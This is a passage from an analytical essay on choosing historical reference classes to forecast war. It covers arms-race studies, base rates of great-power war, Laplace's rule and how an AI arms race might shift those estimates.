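He also thought that war between great powers had become impossible except as a form of suicide, and hoped that governments would see this and settle their disputes in court. The powers went to war in 1914 and fought for more than four years. States borrowed, taxed, rationed food and moved women into factories on a scale he had not expected. He was partly right about how the war would end, since revolutions overthrew the governments of Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary.

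Bloch had better evidence for his forecast about combat than for his forecast about leaders' decisions. He could measure how far a rifle fired, and he could see from Plevna what happened when infantry attacked men in trenches. He had no comparable record of leaders giving up a war because the losses were too great, so he assumed that they would reason as he did. Lieber found that Germany's leaders did not reason this way.

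Many officers avoided Bloch's conclusion by turning to the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 instead. Japanese infantry suffered tens of thousands of casualties in that war but captured Russian trenches and the fortress of Port Arthur. European observers saw the losses, but many decided that determined troops could still attack successfully.

### Four errors

The same mistakes recur in these forecasts, and a forecaster can check for each of them.

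1. Picking cases by their outcome. British planners based their casualty rate on raids on London that had been unusually deadly, and Panetta chose the most famous surprise attack in American history. A forecaster should write down the rule for including a case before looking at how the cases ended. "All raids on Britain" is such a rule, and it would have cut the casualty forecast by two-thirds.

2. Stopping the story at a convenient date. If Allison's team had finished its list in 1945, it would have found 12 wars in 14 cases, or 86 per cent. Mackinder's forecast about the Asian interior looked poor in 1917, impressive in 1950 and poor again in 1991, and people who expected Japan to overtake the United States were extending a line that ended in the 1980s. It helps to work out the rate for several end dates and see whether it moves.

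3. Ignoring technologies that changed little. The United States spent about $1 billion between 1946 and 1961 on a nuclear-powered bomber, and no aircraft ever flew on nuclear power. Such projects rarely appear in histories of warfare. Suppose that officials expected 40 technologies to transform war and 8 did. If the histories mention all 8 but only 4 of the other 32, a reader will find a success rate of 67 per cent when the true rate is 20. Old budgets and procurement plans are a better source than histories, because officials wrote them before anyone knew what would work.

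4. Redefining the class afterwards. In December 2020 some commentators called the SolarWinds breach, in which Russian hackers entered American government networks, a cyber Pearl Harbor. It was espionage and destroyed nothing like a fleet or a power grid. If theft counts, the warning came true many times, but it no longer means what Panetta said. Adding a case that an earlier search missed is legitimate, provided that the rule stays the same and the forecaster publishes both counts.

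People can make these errors honestly. Planners in the 1930s thought it prudent to prepare for the worst, and allowing for heavy air raids is sensible when deciding how many hospital beds to provide. The mistake was to treat a worst-case figure as the most likely one.

### The same test applied to AI

Supporters in Washington of a new Manhattan Project to build advanced AI make the first error. They chose a government programme already known to have succeeded, and a reference class containing only that programme has a success rate of 100 per cent.

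The United States has run other large programmes like the original Manhattan Project. Apollo reached the moon, and Operation Warp Speed helped to produce Covid vaccines within a year. An effort to build a nuclear-powered bomber failed, and the Strategic Defense Initiative spent about $30 billion in its first decade without building a shield against Soviet missiles. The closest case may be the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the Defense Department spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. It aimed to build machines that could see, understand speech and help to plan battles, but fell well short. Counting the Manhattan Project, three of these six programmes succeeded.

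Those six programmes are only the ones that come to mind easily, so 50 per cent is not a proper base rate either. An AI programme today might have a much better chance, because companies have already built systems that do most of what the Defense Department wanted in 1983. But this argument relies on the present state of AI and gets no support from the building of the atomic bomb.

Ding and Dafoe's argument about electricity avoids selective use of history at its most important step. Russia's failure to electrify its army already fit their theory, but they also checked its submarines, where an equally bad record would have removed the theory's best evidence.

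## How far the forecast moves when the reference class changes

A forecaster who avoids selective history still has to choose among several defensible reference classes. For some questions the choice hardly matters because most of the precedents support similar forecasts, but for others it determines the forecast. For example, the estimated chance of a great-power war in the next 20 years is either about 20 per cent or about 90 per cent, depending on the date from which past wars are counted.

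### The five questions side by side

This table puts the earlier answers next to each other. An asterisk marks a precedent that gives two answers to the same question.

| Question | Electricity | Nuclear weapons | Railways and telegraph | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. How soon does military strength change? | Any time from the late 2030s to the 2080s* | Within a few years of a threshold that has no date | In the 2040s, with decision support sooner | No |
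| 2. Do gaps between states widen? | Ding and Dafoe expect wider gaps, Horowitz narrower ones* | They open suddenly, then close among a few states | They open, then close as rivals copy | Partly |
| 3. Does great-power war become more likely? | Little change for about 20 years | More likely while a decisive lead is near, less likely once the leaders can destroy each other* | More likely if one side expects to lose its advantage in speed | No |
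| 4. Do crises become harder to stop? | Little to say | Yes | Yes | Yes, where they answer |
| 5. Can states limit it by agreement? | Only particular weapons | The Baruch Plan failed and the Non-Proliferation Treaty largely worked* | Only particular decisions | Mostly |

The precedents agree most closely on crises and treaties. The agreement on crises is weaker than it looks because it rests on only two precedents, July 1914 and the Cold War. A forecaster who doubts that speed was central to July 1914 has only the Cold War to rely on.

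The range of dates based on electricity is wide enough to include both railway dates. Calling AI a general-purpose technology doesn't narrow the range much, because that class includes both steam and computers. According to the IMF (2025), the productivity gains from computers and communications were unprecedented in speed and size compared with the early impact of steam.

### Four counts of arms races

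Arms races should be easier to count than technological revolutions. An arms race is a rapid, simultaneous military build-up by two rivals, and political scientists have argued since the 1970s about how often a dispute turns into war after one. Wallace's *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979) examined 99 serious disputes between major powers and found that arms races had an enormous effect on the chance of war. Diehl's *Arms Races and Escalation* (1983) recoded the disputes and found no clear effect. Sample's *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) tested several measures on several sets of disputes and found a positive effect every time. Steven Miller's 2025 data set, *mmb_war*, covers 2,324 confrontations between rival states, including minor powers.

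The relative risk in the table is the rate of war after an arms race divided by the rate without one. The last column shows how far chance alone could move it, assuming the disputes are independent.

| Source | Wars after an arms race | Wars without one | Relative risk | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) | 19.4 | 6.3–60 |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) | 1.9 | 0.6–6.0 |
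| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) | 3.2 | 1.7–6.0 |
| *mmb_war* | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) | 2.6 | 1.7–3.9 |

Three of the four ranges overlap substantially. Wallace's does not overlap with any of them, mostly because of how he coded the cases. He split the world wars into pairs of opposing states and counted each pair as a separate dispute, so a war between three allies and two enemies would count as six disputes. These pairs supplied most of his evidence and even included the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, when the wider war was nearly over.

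Wallace's index of arms races was also a problem, because it could make one country arming alone look like a race. He multiplied the growth rates of the two states' military spending, intending the result to be high only when both were arming quickly. But in a hypothetical case where one state's spending grows by 30 per cent and the other's by 3 per cent, the score is 90, while two states that both grow by 9 per cent score 81. Diehl could not reproduce the index because Wallace had not published it.

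Diehl's own summary can mislead in the other direction. He emphasised that almost 77 per cent of the wars followed periods without an arms race, but so did about 85 per cent of all the disputes. Disputes that followed arms races still became wars somewhat more often, but with only 13 such disputes he could not distinguish the difference from chance.

How long after a dispute a researcher looks for a war also matters. Sample found many disputes that Wallace and Diehl had both recorded as arms races without a war, but in which the countries were fighting each other within five years. Her result barely changed when she removed the disputed pairs from the world wars.

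One doubtful case can greatly change an estimate based on a small sample. Miller excludes the 1970s build-up between Somalia and Ethiopia, which went to war in 1977, because the data show only one year of Somali mobilisation. Reclassifying one war as the result of an arms race would raise the relative risk from 2.6 to 2.7 in Miller's data and from 1.9 to 2.6 in Diehl's.

None of this shows that arms races cause wars. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied to Sample that the link could be direct, indirect or spurious. It would be spurious if governments bought weapons because they already expected to fight. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, argued that earlier studies could not separate escalation from deterrence because of how they selected cases. A study that begins with disputes misses every dispute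 that an arms race prevented. For example, with invented numbers, if a group of rivals has 50 disputes without an arms race and 8 per cent become wars, there are four wars. If an arms race cuts the disputes to 20 but 20 per cent of those become wars, there are still four wars, although the relative risk is 2.5.

### Is competition over AI an arms race?

Miller's rule requires two strategic rivals to each increase military spending or personnel by at least 8 per cent a year for three years, with historical evidence that the build-up was not a coincidence. The United States and China are certainly rivals, but companies pay for most AI development, and money spent on commercial data centres is not military spending. China's announced defence budget grew by 7.2 per cent in each year from 2023 to 2025, so on official spending figures the pair just misses the threshold for those years, whatever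 the United States spent.

A forecaster who counts data centres would reach the opposite answer, since investment in them has grown far faster than 8 per cent a year. Crescenzi and Diehl had already recommended relying less on military budgets, and AI makes their advice more pressing. Calling the competition an arms race raises the forecast chance that a confrontation becomes a war from 8 to 21 per cent on Miller's rates, and from 4 to 82 per cent on Wallace's. A sensible forecast would apply only part of a doubling or tripling, because nobody has shown that arms races cause the increase or that it extends to private investment in computing.

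### The chance of a great-power war within 20 years

These rates all describe what happens once a dispute has begun. Estimating the chance of a great-power war over a fixed period requires a count of wars and a count of years.

The longest record, Levy's *War in the modern great power system* (2014), covers 1495 to 1975. Its list, which Goldstein reprints in *Data Analysis 3*, has 119 wars that involved a great power, 64 of them with great powers on both sides. *The Long Peace* (Siverson and Ward, 2002) lists ten such wars since 1816. The most recent such war in both lists is the Korean War, in which China fought the United States, Britain and France, so both counts can be extended to the end of 2025 without adding any wars.

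If wars arrive at a constant average rate, the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−rate × years). The 64 wars in 531 years give a rate of 0.12 a year, or an average of 2.4 wars in 20 years. The chance of no war in 20 years is exp(−2.4), or about 9 per cent, so the chance of at least one is about 91 per cent. All the forecasts in this table are only illustrations of the method, and they do not account for AI.

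| Record | Wars | Years | Chance of war in 20 years | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 1495, Levy's list | 64 | 531 | 91% | 84–95% |
| Since 1816, Siverson and Ward's list | 10 | 210 | 61% | 37–83% |
| Since 1816, without Korea | 9 | 210 | 58% | 32–80% |
| Since 1816, only the two world wars | 2 | 210 | 17% | 2–50% |
| Since 1946, with Korea | 1 | 80 | 22% | 1–75% |
| Since 1946, without Korea | 0 | 80 | 0% | 0–60% |

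The 91 per cent forecast is the most precise because it draws on a large sample, but it is the least useful because the rate behind it belonged to a world of dynastic states. Of Levy's 64 wars, 55 began before 1816, and Goldstein counts only three years without a great-power war between 1511 and 1606. Fifteen of the 64 wars were against the Ottoman Empire, and leaving them out lowers the forecast only to 84 per cent.

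The two lists also differ more than their totals do. Levy has nine great-power wars since 1816 and Siverson and Ward have ten, but only eight are on both lists. Levy includes foreign intervention in the Russian Civil War. Siverson and Ward omit it but include the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 and a border battle between the Soviet Union and Japan in 1938. Levy counts Japan as a great power only from 1905, too late for the Russo-Japanese War to qualify.

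The formula assumes that wars begin at a constant rate, which raises every figure in the table. Levy found that war is most likely while another war is under way, and that this effect disappears once the fighting ends. Wars therefore come in clusters, with longer gaps between them than a constant rate implies. At least one of Siverson and Ward's wars began in 99 of the 191 possible 20-year periods that started between 1816 and 2006. That is 52 per cent, while the formula gives 61 per cent.

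### Korea and the problem of zero

Whether the Korean War counts as a great power war depends on whether China was a great power in 1950. The standard data sets classify it as one, but some scholars have questioned this. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* leaves the war out, since it says the most powerful countries have not fought each other directly since the Second World War.

Without Korea, the record since 1946 contains no great-power wars, so the formula gives a forecast of zero, but 80 years without such a war don't justify certainty of peace. Laplace's rule, the method that gave a 22 per cent chance of a cyber Pearl Harbor, avoids a forecast of zero by adding two imaginary periods to the record, one with a war and one without. But its answer depends on the unit of time. Dividing the 80 years into four blocks of 20 gives a 17 per cent chance of war in the next 20 years, while counting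 in single years gives 19.8 per cent. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) propose a correction in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*. After n years without an event, the chance of at least one in the next m years is m/(m + n). Here that is 20/100, or 20 per cent, whatever the unit of time.

With that correction, counting Korea raises the forecast only from 20 to 22 per cent. A more optimistic convention, which adds half a war to the record, gives 12 per cent. The choice of starting date affects the forecast much more than either of these choices.

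### Is the long peace unusual?

The case for starting in 1946 is that something changed after the Second World War. Clauset published a test of this idea in 2018 and restates the test in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019). Of the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, he classed the deadliest quarter as "large", which meant at least 26,625 battle deaths. Ten large wars began between 1914 and 1939, and only five between 1940 and 2003.

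Clauset then simulated many alternative histories. He kept the year in which each war began but drew its size at random from the whole record, so the chance that any given war would be large stayed constant over time. Sixty-two per cent of these histories included a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. He estimates that the pattern would have to last about another century before anyone could distinguish it from luck. The same model gives a 43 per cent chance per century of a war as deadly as the Second World War, or about 11 per cent in 20 years.

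This is good evidence that a long quiet period proves little, but weaker evidence that nothing changed, because a test that needs another hundred years of peace to detect a change would miss most real changes. Clauset also counts wars between any two states, while "the long peace" usually refers to peace among the strongest states.

Other researchers have reached different conclusions from similar data. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) detects shifts around 1910 and 1950, and others in the 1830s and in 1994. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (van Weezel, 2020) finds no evidence of decline in the raw sizes of wars. In the Mershon Center's *What's preventing next world war?*, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller reports no downward trend over 200 years, except that conflicts began less often after the Cold War. These studies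 mostly measure deaths, so they do not settle how often great powers fight each other.

The peace looks much more unusual when only great powers are counted. Siverson and Ward quote Levy's earlier estimate that, based on the previous five centuries, the chance of no war among the leading states from 1945 to 1989 was about 0.5 per cent. They object that there were fewer great powers after 1945, and so fewer pairs that could have fought. An average year had about 20 such pairs between 1871 and 1913, and about 12 between 1947 and 2000.

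In their tables, seven pairs went to war in 1,476 pair-years from 1816 to 1913, a rate of 0.47 per cent. From 1947 to 2000, three pairs did so in about 630 pair-years, almost exactly the same rate. All three later pairs fought in Korea, so whether the rate stayed level or fell to zero depends on one country's status in 1950. Even at the earlier rate, the chance that no pair would fight in the later period was about 5 per cent.

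The comparison also leaves out 1914 to 1945, which Siverson and Ward treat as an interruption in a generally peaceful history. A forecaster can't leave those years out, because the forecast is about another interruption of that kind. With them included, the evidence that great-power war became rarer after 1945 is fairly strong, though it can't show whether nuclear weapons were the reason.

### Combining the classes

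A forecaster can weight all three records instead of picking one. If the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ sum to one, the combined forecast is w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃, where the chances p₁, p₂ and p₃ are 91, 61 and 22 per cent. The weights below are illustrative.

| Weight on the record since 1495 | Since 1816 | Since 1946 | Combined chance in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 68% |
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 58% |
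| 10% | 30% | 60% | 41% |
| 0% | 20% | 80% | 30% |

Moving ten points of weight from the longest record to the shortest lowers the forecast by about seven points. Equal weights are hard to defend because they give a third of the weight to a record made up mostly of wars before 1816. Structured analogies also did worse when Green and Armstrong pooled every case than when they used only the closest one.

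The record can help set the weights. Suppose a forecaster is unsure whether the pre-1946 rate of great-power war, about 7 per cent a year, stayed the same or fell to 1 per cent afterwards. The unchanged rate would produce exactly one war in 80 years about 2 per cent of the time, and the lower rate would do so about 36 per cent of the time. A forecaster who began with equal confidence in both should therefore give the unchanged rate a weight of 6 per cent and forecast a 21 per cent chance of war in 20 years. One who began 90 per cent sure that the rate had not changed should lower that weight to 35 per cent and forecast a 38 per cent chance of war over the same period.

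The evidence therefore brings the two people closer without making them agree. It probably brings them too close, because the 1 per cent figure was made up by looking at the peaceful record it is supposed to explain.

Stephen Clare, a researcher on great-power conflict, has made a similar judgement. According to *Can a war cause human extinction?*, he put the chance of a direct great-power conflict this century at around 45 per cent, and was more confident that the risk had fallen since 1945 than that it had stayed constant. Spread evenly over 2022 to 2100, that is about 14 per cent in 20 years. That figure is lower than every combination in the table, but well inside the range for the record since 1946.

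### Adding AI

An arms race over AI would raise these figures, and studies of past arms races suggest by how much. Multiplying the underlying rate of war by 2.6, the relative risk in *mmb_war*, raises the combined forecast of war within 20 years from 30 to 60 per cent. Diehl's relative risk would raise it to 49 per cent, and Wallace's would make war almost certain.

Those results assume that the competition is an arms race, that arms races cause wars, and that the number of disputes stays the same. For illustration, if a forecaster gives all three assumptions together a one in four chance of being true, the forecast becomes 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 30, or about 38 per cent, so AI adds about eight points. Moving from the bottom row of the weights table to the top adds 38 points. When to start counting and what counts as a great power get the least attention in arguments about AI and war, but these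 two choices can change the forecast more than the forecaster's view of AI does.

### What experts expect AI to resemble

A survey of experts could in principle supply the weights for the technological precedents. The closest to this is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In April and May 2026, it asked AI specialists, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records) how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. Respondents used a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

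| Level by 2040 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 8, such as electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 9, such as agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 10, such as the rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |
| Level 8 or above | 70% | 65.5% |

Among experts who answered both surveys, 53 per cent now thought level 8 the most likely outcome, up from 38 per cent nine months earlier, in the summer of 2025. The panel may still be underestimating how fast AI is improving. Its median forecasts for the longest software task that AI would complete reliably by the end of 2026 were between three and four hours, and a model reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed.

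The question was about overall impact on society, so the 35 per cent for electricity's level does not translate into a 35 per cent weight on the electricity precedent for war. A technology could match electricity's total effect but arrive as suddenly as the atomic bomb, or it could transform offices and hospitals without changing the balance of power. The answers do undermine any forecast that treats AI as a minor technology.

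A survey about war gives much more pessimistic answers than the base rates. For *Welcome to 2036*, Aylward, Engelke and colleagues (2026) asked 447 strategists and foresight specialists about the next ten years, and more than 40 per cent expected another world war with several fronts. The formula gives a 9 per cent chance of a world war in a decade if only the two since 1816 count as precedents.

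The two figures are closer than they look, because the 40 per cent is a share of respondents rather than a probability. If those who answered yes were the ones who put the chance above half, the group's average estimate could be anywhere between 20 and 70 per cent. But even 20 per cent is twice the base rate. The respondents may know something that the record of past wars doesn't include, such as how tense relations over Taiwan have become. Seventy per cent of them expected China to try to take the island by force within ten years, up from 50 per cent two years earlier, and opinions that change so quickly are a poor substitute for a long record.

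### Disagreement between classes and uncertainty within them

A forecast can be uncertain because nobody knows which reference class to use, or because the right class contains too few cases. The three war records allow a rough estimate of how much each of these contributes. The total variance, or average squared distance from the mean, is the variance between the classes plus the average variance within them. Each record's standard deviation, the square root of its variance, is roughly a quarter of its 95 per cent range. With equal weights on the three records, about five-sixths of the total variance lies between the classes. With no weight on the record since 1495, 20 per cent on the one since 1816 and 80 per cent on the one since 1946, that share falls to a little under half.

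For arms races, the estimates differ tenfold when Wallace's study is included, far more than chance could move most of them. Excluding it narrows the range to between 1.9 and 3.2, while chance alone could move Diehl's estimate from 0.6 to 6. Most of the disagreement between the studies therefore came from the coding choices that inflated Wallace's figure, and the rest comes mainly from small samples.

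Once a forecaster has decided that the years since 1945 are the best guide to great-power war, further argument about reference classes can't narrow a range of 1 to 75 per cent, and waiting helps only slowly. If the great powers stay at peace for another 20 years, the forecast for the following 20 will fall from 22 per cent to 18 per cent.
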